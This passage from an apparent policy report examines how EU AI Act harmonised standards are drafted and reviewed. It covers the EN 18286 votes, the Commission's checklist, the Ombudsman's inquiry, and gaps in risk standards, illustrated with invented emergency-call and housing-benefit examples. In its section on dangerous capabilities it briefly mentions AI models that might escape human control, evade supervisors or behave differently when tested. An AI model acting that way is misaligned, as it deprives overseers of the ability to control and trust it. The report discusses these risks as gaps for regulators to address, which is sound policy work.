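The Commission could also appoint experts for high-risk systems. If standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications", technical rules of its own. One of Gornet's interviewees thought the Commission could keep lobbyists out by choosing experts it trusted, while another warned that this would give up the consensus that makes a standard legitimate. Several expected the Commission to lack the technical knowledge and hire the same people from JTC 21.

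The code may be temporary, because the Act allows model providers to rely on it only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. If the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for one, the requirement about deceptive models will need a committee's support, and someone who understands the problem will need to put in the 900 hours.

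## Who checks a finished draft for errors of judgement?

If the drafters of a risk clause lack some of the expertise they need, later readers may still catch their mistakes. National bodies vote on a European AI standard, European Commission officials then decide whether to cite it, and governments or the European Parliament can object afterwards.

Suppose a draft standard covers software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. One clause requires the provider to test the software on 1,000 recorded calls and allows it to pass if it ranks no more than 2 per cent of them too low. The wording is clear and anyone can repeat the test. But if 10 of the calls are cardiac arrests, the software could rank all 10 too low and still pass, with an error rate of 1 per cent. An emergency doctor would probably notice the problem at once, but someone who checks only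 the wording, the cross-references and the fit with the Act might never see it.

### Two votes on quality management

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the requested AI standards to pass all the checks up to citation. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies could comment and vote during those twelve weeks, while seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, such as Equinet, could only comment.

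The draft failed both approval criteria, which are based on countries and population. ETUC reported 1,288 comments on the 55-page draft, or about 23 per page.

The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the working group only had to deal with the disputed answers at its London meeting in March. ETUC doesn't say how many there were. If the group had discussed every comment, five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

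The second vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards. The draft evidently passed, because *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the standard as published in July. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal.

There is little public evidence of what the working group changed between the votes, because CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating bodies. Outsiders can't read the comments or the reasons countries gave for voting against. Two changes are visible in the scope, though neither affects how a company should judge a risk. The enquiry draft covered the "maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system for any organisation that provides AI systems. The later scope on iTeh Standards no longer mentions improvement, and adds that the standard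 is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, perhaps because some countries had worried about burdening other organisations.

### What a vote can catch

The failed vote in January shows that national bodies do not approve everything JTC 21 sends them. But a vote is poorly suited to correcting one bad clause, because a national body that likes 54 pages of a draft and thinks one page is dangerous has to decide whether to hold up the whole text. In this case, companies were already waiting for it. National bodies also appoint JTC 21's experts, so a blind spot that the drafters share with their colleagues at home is likely to survive the vote.

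The voters also had to judge the quality management draft without an important companion text. For the scope and strength of fundamental rights, the draft referred readers to Annex F of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was still a working draft. When prEN 18228 went to its own enquiry in May 2026, its guidance on rights was in Annex C. The editor may have corrected the reference before publication, but a national body voting in January could not have learned from the quality management draft how a provider should weigh an interference with privacy.

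EN 18286 is a fairly easy test of the system for the same reason. Its enquiry draft had about a page on a provider's actions to address product risks, and two pages of optional guidance on consulting people about their rights and estimating the effects on them. The harder decisions about risk are in prEN 18228, so the success of EN 18286 is weak evidence of how well the same checks will work there.

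### The Commission's own reviewers

The Commission can hire outside specialists, known as harmonised standards assessment consultants, to check a text before it decides whether to cite it. For the AI Act, it chose to rely on its own staff from two units of its AI Office and from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that its own officials, who attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, can spot problems early. It added that when it relied on consultants, standards commonly arrived with faults that led to rejection or further revision.

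The arrangement also has a weakness, because the reviewers may be too familiar with the draft. The AI Office unit that supplies most of the Commission's observers in JTC 21 also took part in the February 2025 review, and the Commission named it as a source of expertise for the final one. Someone who has spent two years explaining the Act to the drafters will know the draft well, but may find it awkward to reject and may no longer notice its assumptions. An outside consultant would see it for the first time, but might know less about AI. The Commission could use both kinds of reviewer for the risk management standard, where a missed error would matter most.

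The Ombudsman asked whether the Commission had the in-house expertise for this job. The Commission answered that the AI Office had technical expertise in AI and in standardisation, but did not mention risk management or fundamental rights. It also assessed its own performance, writing that the February 2025 review had "confirmed that it has the necessary expertise".

The dozen officials who carried out that review used the same checklist they were to use for finished standards. They reported problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure, scope and fit with one another. These were useful to find, but none was a misjudged risk. However, the reply lists only the main problems, and the drafts may have been too rough at that stage for anyone to assess their risk clauses properly.

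### What the checklist tests

CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed on the checklist to guide the outside consultants. The Commission's reply describes six of the checklist's criteria. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented clause on emergency calls.

| Criterion | Requirement | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.13 | The standard is coherent with EU law | Passes, unless a reviewer thinks the limit is too lax for Article 9 |
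| 1.2.14 | Clear wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Passes |
| 1.2.15 and 1.2.16 | The standard avoids interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably | Passes |
| 1.2.17 | Tests are reproducible and appropriate, and show compliance objectively | Reproducible, but "appropriate" depends on the reviewer |
| 1.2.18 | Requirements concern the product, not the company's competence or resources | Passes |

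None of the six criteria directly tests whether a limit on harm is sensible or whether the drafters have missed a hazard. A reviewer who already suspected a problem could raise it under "appropriate" or under coherence with the law. The Commission also said it would assess whether a standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection" with regard to the Act's requirements, and that phrase is broad enough to cover the cardiac arrests. But the reviewer would have to think of them without any prompt from these criteria.

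At the IETF, a security specialist reads nearly every draft to look for security problems. Neither CEN-CENELEC nor the Commission has described a similar reader for risk judgements. JTC 21 does have a Technical Coherence Forum, which Commission officials attend, but two standards can be consistent with each other and still set a bad limit.

The ban on arbitrary choices may even push drafters towards the wrong kind of clause. Smith takes it to mean that a European standard can't let a provider select from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. If officials apply it that way, they should find it harder still to accept prEN 18228, which lets a provider choose its own limit for acceptable harm. The drafters could reply that a choice based on "objective criteria" isn't arbitrary. Or they could satisfy a strict reviewer by writing a fixed number into the standard, such as the 2 per cent for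 emergency calls, which would be easy to verify but could still be badly wrong.

### May a standard require competent people?

Criterion 1.2.18 excludes resources and competence, so it appears to rule out clause 4.3 of prEN 18228, on the competence of the provider's personnel. EN 18286 is better evidence of how strictly officials apply the criterion. Its enquiry draft, as previewed on iTeh Standards, had clauses called "Resources" and "Competence", and the Commission has since cited the standard. Unless the drafters removed both clauses after the enquiry, officials must have made an exception.

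They had good grounds for one, because Article 17 of the Act regulates how a company organises itself and requires its quality management system to include resource management.

Article 9 also regulates a process, but it doesn't list the provider's staff or resources in the same way. So an official who wanted clause 4.3 removed would have a somewhat stronger case than with EN 18286. The drafters could avoid the argument by referring to the competence clause in EN 18286, which many providers of high-risk systems will follow anyway. The formal conflict probably won't stop prEN 18228.

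The criterion may do more harm by discouraging drafters from being specific. For the emergency software, a useful requirement would be that someone with experience of emergency medicine helps set the limits. A reviewer who followed the criterion would prefer a requirement on the software itself, such as a separate and much stricter limit for life-threatening calls. Such a requirement is better when the drafters know which calls matter. In prEN 18228, the drafters can't know this for every product and have left the limit to the provider, so the quality of the decision depends on who makes it. Drafters who leave a judgement to a company have more reason than most to specify who is fit to make it.

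### Objections and common specifications

If the Commission misses an error, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard on the ground that it does not fully satisfy the law it is meant to cover. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation. A restriction could work well for a single bad clause. For example, the Commission might leave the emergency-call standard in place but remove the presumption of conformity from the 2 per cent limit.

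An outsider, such as a doctor or a safety researcher, can't make a formal objection herself and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to make one. The Commission would then rule on a text it had already approved. It may well be willing to correct itself, especially if someone has been hurt by then, but objections are better suited to fixing a standard after approval than to catching errors before it.

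The Commission could also fall back on common specifications, which are its own technical rules under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. Guidance can help a company understand its duties, but following it doesn't give the company the presumption of conformity.

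Common specifications are a more credible remedy for a missing standard than for a misjudged one, because a missing standard is obvious, while the Commission would have to recognise a bad limit before replacing it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and do more to balance the interests represented. Two months earlier it had sent the Commission a paper by an outside lawyer, who argued that the EU's rule-of-law principles apply to how these standards are made.

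The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, quoted the Commission's January 2025 response to the Observatory, which said that the Commission "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce, or for how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". She sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect several sets of documents, including the results of its interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

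The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after her deadline. It called the quotation incomplete because the same response had also mentioned its power to endorse or refuse finished standards. It accepted that it had to monitor the process and assess the final texts, and pointed to guidance it had written for its officials since the 2016 judgment. But it argued that it is "not empowered to interfere" in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

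The limit in the emergency-call clause is technical content, so on one reading the Commission should leave it alone. The limit also determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9, so on another reading the Commission must reject it if it is too lax. The reply doesn't explain how officials would decide which reading applies, so a cautious official who knows little about emergency medicine would have an excuse to accept the clause.

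On 30 April the European Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to make it inclusive. Transparency was still unresolved. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require the standards bodies to be more open, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026, sixteen months after the complaint, and found no maladministration. According to the summary of the decision, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more, and standards went through "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approved them. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.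 Two days later, her office put the call for transparency in the headline of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

The finding about the review deserves some weight, because her inquiry had received documents from the Commission that the public has not seen. But the Commission had cited only one of the requested AI standards by then, and that one contained few difficult decisions about risk. An ombudsman also examines whether an institution has behaved properly, not whether a limit on harm is sound. Officials can review a text seriously, clause by clause, and still miss the cardiac arrests. The summary also includes no judgement on the claim by Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies were creating "permissive, light-weight standards". Somebody would have to assess the content of the clauses to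 settle that claim.

### Why transparency would help to catch errors

An outside doctor could find out from the minutes whether anyone in the working group had mentioned cardiac arrests, and what the others had answered. She might learn that the group had a good reason for its limit, or that nobody had thought about cardiac arrests. She couldn't learn this from the finished clause alone, because it would read the same in either case.

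The Commission has resisted this kind of access. It told the Ombudsman that it had to refuse to release the preparatory documents because doing so would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. CEN and CENELEC sell standards, so a leaked draft could plausibly cost them money, but publishing a record of who objected to a clause and why seems less likely to.

The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the word "encouraged" suggests that she thought the Commission could press the standards bodies more easily than order them. The Commission has some leverage because it gives them grants, and its AI request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and civil society to take part. It could ask them to include the kinds of expertise in each working group. They could do this without disclosing names or draft text, so the objections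 about privacy and sales would hardly apply.

### A new regulation on standardisation

Adach gives several reasons for replacing the 2012 regulation on standardisation, including that the legal status of harmonised standards is uncertain and that the old system has difficulty keeping up with software. The Commission's proposal covers common specifications, adds requirements on transparency and inclusivity, and would create a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, welcomed the proposal, mainly because it expects open-source communities to benefit.

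The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the new rules will probably come too late for the first edition of prEN 18228. In the longer run, the centre would be a good place for reviewers who know about particular kinds of harm, if the legislators give it that task and the money to pay them.

A smaller change would not need a new law. CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed the checklist between themselves, so they could add a criterion to it. The criterion might require a written opinion on each limit on harm in a draft, and on each clause that lets a company set such a limit, from someone who knows that kind of harm and did not help write the draft.

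## Do the standards have gaps, and is missing expertise the cause?

Researchers who compare AI standards with their purpose keep finding the same gaps. For example, no standard from the four bodies sets a general limit on acceptable risk, and few deal with models that might escape human control. Missing expertise is probably not the main cause of most of these gaps. Drafters left some subjects out deliberately, and the research on others is unsettled. Missing expertise is most plausible as a cause of the standards' weak treatment of fundamental rights.

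### How researchers looked for gaps

An early comparison, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), derives six qualities of a good standard from the Act and the Commission's request. It then goes through the ten requested subjects and notes where ISO and IEC work falls short. It found the familiar problem that international standards address risks to organisations' objectives rather than harm to people. It also found that they failed to cover many modern systems, such as generative AI, and that work on AI-specific attacks was mostly guidance, which can't bring a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 was still writing its own drafts, so the JRC was advising the drafters on what to include rather than assessing their work.

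A few months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had compared AI standards with those of established industries and expected the gap to be hard to fill.

The AI Standards Lab, a research group, started from the dangers instead of the law. For *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) searched the literature for ways general-purpose AI can cause harm and for measures against them. They mostly left out measures that ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and two information security standards already described, so their measures are roughly a list of what those four standards lacked, although they did not present it as one. The catalogue, which they warn is not exhaustive, has sections on deception, on models that recognise their own situation, and on models that copy themselves. It is in the public domain,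 so a drafter can paste an entry straight into a standard.

Two later comparisons concern the most advanced models. One, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), compared risk management standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in which each company sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it would do about them. The standards had a mature method but were often abstract and rarely called for outside testing. The companies named specific dangers but often didn't explain what they meant by risk or why they had chosen a threshold.

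*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established methods, and poor application of agreed methods. It is the closest published work to a test of causes, though it covers problems across the whole field, not missing clauses in a particular standard.

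*AI Agents Under EU Law*, a legal analysis by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed comparison for AI agents. They worked from JTC 21's January 2026 drafts, but confidentiality rules let them quote only the one on quality management. For the others, they inferred from the Act what a standard would have to contain, so their statements about those drafts are partly predictions.

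James Gealy, who co-leads work on prEN 18228, co-wrote the paper on agents and both works by Ziosi and colleagues. The comparisons therefore have some inside knowledge behind them but are not fully independent of the committees. His co-authorship also shows that at least one person in a senior drafting role knew about many of these gaps.

### Telling the causes apart

A subject may be missing from a standard for at least four reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

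| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The subject was outside the mandate | The Commission's request, the standard's scope or a group's charter excludes it | Usually |
| Nobody present understood it | Minutes and comments never mention it, although specialists elsewhere were writing about it | Only the specialists' work |
| Somebody proposed it and lost | An earlier draft or a comment contains it, and the group rejected it | Rarely |
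| The science is unsettled | Specialists who can write what they like also disagree or leave it out | Yes |

The middle two are the hardest to tell apart because all of JTC 21's ongoing projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

The causes can also combine. A committee without specialists may agree on a narrow scope because it doesn't feel able to handle the subject, and the resulting gap then appears to come only from the committee's mandate. Lack of time may also cause gaps, as with the catalogue of AI risks that JTC 21 postponed.

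Comparing the standards with similar texts written by specialists is a partial test that doesn't require the minutes. If the specialists left the same gap, adding specialists to the committee would probably not have closed it. Two useful comparisons are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose chairs included well-known safety researchers, and the safety frameworks of the companies, which employ many people who study dangerous AI. Both comparisons are imperfect, because companies have commercial reasons to stay vague and the code's chairs had to consider what companies would sign.

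### What the current texts cover

| Alleged gap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No acceptable level of risk | Still open: providers set their own criteria under prEN 18228 |
| Dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Little in published international standards, some in European drafts, more in the code of practice |
| Thin treatment of fundamental rights | Partly closed: prEN 18228 counts interference with a right as harm, but its annex on weighing rights is only guidance |
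| Procedures in place of tests of outcome | Partly closed: drafts on accuracy, robustness, bias and language model testing are under way |
| Agents that act together | Mostly open, though drafters have begun work on parts of it |

### An acceptable level of risk

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to check claims for housing benefit, a high-risk use under the Act. The agent reads each file, consults other departments' systems and can suspend a payment. If it wrongly suspends 1 claim in 200, a city with 20,000 claimants will leave 100 households without money for rent. Neither the city nor the agent's supplier would find a rule on whether this is too many.

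*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) finds that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. But neither the AI Act nor the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, defines "acceptable", according to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), and prEN 18228 leaves the provider to decide what is acceptable.

The drafters knew about this gap, because they wrote it into the scope. Their mandate probably explains most of the gap. The Commission wanted a small number of standards for all kinds of high-risk AI, with rules for particular sectors only where necessary. The JRC accepted that such standards might not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards, calls the demand for standards that are both generic and sensitive to context "a hardly feasible ambition".

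The comparison with texts by specialists is further evidence against missing expertise as the cause. The code of practice lets companies define their own acceptance criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically describe the risk they will tolerate with words like "severe" or "acceptable", without specifying what would satisfy or violate them. In the 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues list seven open problems in setting criteria, accepting risk and deciding on release. They attribute four to a poor fit with established methods, three to poor application, and none to a lack of scientific consensus.

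Someone may still have proposed more and failed to get it adopted. The drafters dropped methods for judging whether a risk is acceptable from the scope of prEN 18228, but such methods are different from a set level of acceptable risk, and the reason for the change is not public.

Experts on particular uses could still help. Someone who has run a benefits office would know how quickly a missed payment leads to eviction, and could propose a limit for benefits software. But a committee writing one standard for every sector has no obvious place to put that limit.

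### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Part of this gap in Europe follows from the mandate, which leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The JRC still expected the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such a model, as the city's agent might. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18228 requires a provider to take account of a system's autonomy and of how far its behaviour adapts during use. That could lead a careful provider to ask whether an agent might evade its supervisors, but a less careful one could describe the agent's autonomy without considering evasion.

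The international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 came out in 2023, and their drafters did most of the work before general-purpose models were in wide use, so age explains part of the gap. But researchers were already writing about loss of control in those years, and a committee that included some of them might have added at least a warning. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, later showed that outsiders could extend the guidance. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adapted ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework to general-purpose models. It is reasonable to suspect that missing expertise also contributed to the gap in the 2023 texts, but confirming this would require SC 42's records.

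The science on remedies is unsettled. The 2026 review lists two questions about controlling a model on which there is no consensus: how to steer its behaviour reliably, and how to make it permanently forget dangerous knowledge, which users can often restore. It also notes that there is no relevant historical data from which to estimate the probability of loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the companies' frameworks a median score of 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, the lowest for any part of risk treatment.

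But uncertainty about how to address a risk is a poor reason to leave it out of a standard. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that knowledge of the risk sources in their catalogue is already part of the state of the art, which the standards must reflect, even where the measures against those risks are experimental. On this view, a standard could require providers to check whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, without prescribing a fix.

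The specialists who wrote the code of practice included loss of control, but they also had a mandate that JTC 21 lacked. That lack of a mandate is probably why Europe has no separate standard on the subject, and any clause on remedies would probably be weak because the science is unsettled. Missing expertise is a less likely explanation for prEN 18228, since someone from SaferAI co-leads it.

### Fundamental rights

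The JRC said that considering health, safety and fundamental rights was new to AI standards. JTC 21's drafters have since done a good deal of work on it, but they left how to weigh rights to an optional annex.

Some evidence suggests that the committee struggled with the subject. The Commission's officials are formally observers, but Hennessy and Mügge, drawing on documents, conferences and ten interviews, report that the EU by its own admission took an exceptionally active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The experts may not have understood the law well enough, or they may have understood it and disagreed with the Commission about how strict to be. The paper can't settle this because most people would speak to the two researchers only off the record.

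Access is another reason to suspect missing expertise, because many rights specialists work in civil society groups, which have struggled to take part.

Unsettled science is a weaker excuse here. Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can measure harm to a right, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act makes protecting rights and quantifying risk depend on each other. There are also workable methods that don't use numbers. Mantelero (2026) wrote one for EU-funded researchers in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. As Rijo (2026) describes it in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately and never averages across rights. If the city's agent posed a very high risk to privacy and a low risk of discrimination, the result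 would still show the very high privacy risk, which an average could make look moderate.

Mantelero's note is advice, not official EU guidance. It came out in May 2026, the month prEN 18228 went to enquiry, so the drafters could hardly have used the finished version. But it shows that a specialist could write down a usable method.

The mandate may partly explain the thinness. In its checklist, the Commission tells drafters to avoid interpreting the law, which makes it hard to explain how to weigh one right against another. The Act also separately requires certain deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assess its effects on rights. The Commission is handling that duty through an official questionnaire instead of a standard, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

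Missing expertise is therefore a plausible partial cause, and the evidence for it is stronger here than for the other gaps. The minutes could still change that conclusion if they show that rights specialists asked for a mandatory annex and the working group refused, because the committee would then have had the knowledge and chosen not to use it.

### Procedures in place of tests

The JRC wanted providers to show through testing that their measures work. International standards require much less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't mention hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The closest provision is a control on verification, under which an organisation must define and document its own measures. The supplier of the city's agent could therefore document a careful procedure that never checks whether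 the agent invents benefit rules.

Management standards leave out technical detail largely by design. A management standard is supposed to suit any organisation, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes ISO/IEC and NIST documents of this kind as "intentionally high-level". They don't specify, for example, when a system should check whether an agent needs approval, or how it should block an unsafe action. Some engineers know how to do this, but their instructions would belong in a different sort of document.

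The obstacle for the European drafts is partly about values, because a test needs a pass mark and setting one is a value judgment. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that EU standardisation typically avoids hard normative questions. It suggests that standards for specific tasks might address them, and JTC 21 is working on reports on computer vision and language. The same difficulty affects prEN 18283, the draft on bias, which opened for comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) argues that companies keep considerable power over what counts as fair.

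Nannini and colleagues say there are almost no validated ways to evaluate how several AI agents behave together, because the tools and the agents both vary from one run to the next. Even a committee full of evaluation specialists would not yet have a reliable test to put in a standard.

### Agents that work together

The city's agent might have a second agent, run by the tax office, check a claimant's income. If the second agent detects something odd about her landlord and opens an investigation of him, the city's system has affected someone who never applied for anything. ISO/IEC 42005, SC 42's 2025 standard on impact assessment, has a procedure for identifying affected people, but Nannini and colleagues find that it gives no method for tracing effects from one agent to the next. SC 42's draft guidance on human oversight has a related flaw, because it assumes that a system presents separate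 results to a human reviewer.

Agents can also change after an assessor has approved them. Some changes are harmless, such as choosing a different tool from a list the provider has already tested. Others happen gradually, as an agent builds a memory of past cases or finds new ways to combine its tools. If the provider can't trace these gradual changes, it can't show that the agent still meets the Act's requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes can't be traced cannot currently comply.

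American frameworks have a similar weakness, according to *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Mallah told NIST that certifying agents one at a time gives a false sense of security, because groups of agents can do things that no single agent was designed to do.

Timing is a good explanation for the attacks missing from the European cyber security draft, prEN 18282. Two important surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafters to use, though the draft does flag agents that can run arbitrary code as a risk. Its enquiry opened in May 2026, so specialists have since had a chance to point out the missing attacks. If the final text still omits them, timing will no longer explain the gap well.

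The gaps at ETSI and the IETF are easier to classify because the mandates excluded the missing topics. The British government limited the code of practice behind ETSI's EN 304 223 to attacks, and the IETF's proposed charter for agent communication excluded agents' behaviour. However, a group's members may have chosen its mandate to match what they knew.

### Is acceptable risk a technical question?

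Engineers in older industries do use numerical risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples in the 2026 review. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that limit, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

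Some researchers want to do the same for AI. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that AI companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders can't easily compare them. They propose deriving common ones. For misuse in cyber attacks or biology, they model how an AI system could contribute to harm, estimate the expected harm and work back to the capability that should trigger action. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead. They acknowledge that some of the necessary evidence is missing. On this view, deciding what risk is acceptable is difficult, but it is still mostly a job for people who can build good risk models.

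Those who disagree can use the same examples. The Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, sets the limit on catastrophic accidents that aircraft makers have to meet. Anterola and colleagues can calculate expected harm, but someone still has to decide how much is too much. Gipiškis and colleagues say judging acceptability is arguably the most difficult step for general-purpose AI, because it combines moral and technical judgement. They argue that under the AI Act neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral part of the decision alone, and that it should involve finding out what society accepts.

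The example of the city's agent shows that engineers can answer only part of the question. Suppose they find that sending doubtful cases to a human official would cut wrongful suspensions from 100 households to 20, at a cost of €300,000 a year. The city would pay €3,750 for each household it spared (€300,000 ÷ 80). Engineers can establish that figure, and a bad estimate could easily lead to a bad decision. But they have no special authority to decide whether keeping a family's rent money safe is worth €3,750. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* reads the Act as calling for a balance between the risk to rights and the system's purpose, so someone still has to decide how much weight each should get.

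Acceptable risk is therefore partly a technical question. A committee that lacks experts may not notice what the choices are. Experts allow it to describe the choices accurately, but it still lacks the authority to make some of them.

### Choices for legislators and courts

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2023 that neither the AI Act nor the standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions the Act raises. If that is right, recruiting more safety researchers to JTC 21 would improve the analysis but leave the same people deciding how much harm others must bear. According to earlier research cited by Hennessy and Mügge, politicians accept such arrangements because a standards body can settle a sensitive issue in technical terms, away from public scrutiny.

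Legislators could set an outer limit and leave the details to others, much as with the British nuclear figures. For benefit claims, they might set a maximum rate of wrongful suspensions and require providers to go lower wherever they reasonably can. A company would still have choices, but it couldn't choose a limit ten times as lax as its competitor's. Legislators are slow, though, and few could name a sensible error rate for software they have never used. A parliament that picked a number without expert advice might ban a useful system or permit an error-prone one.

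Governments haven't agreed on risk thresholds for the most advanced models either. A goal of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul was to define the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had since published a set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

Courts and equality bodies can decide individual cases without waiting for a standard. Napolitano describes a February 2025 ruling by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts. Both bodies ruled before JTC 21 had finished its standard on bias. But such rulings come after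 people have missed the jobs, and they depend on somebody noticing the pattern. The households that lose their rent money might never learn that the city's agent made the same mistake with 99 others.
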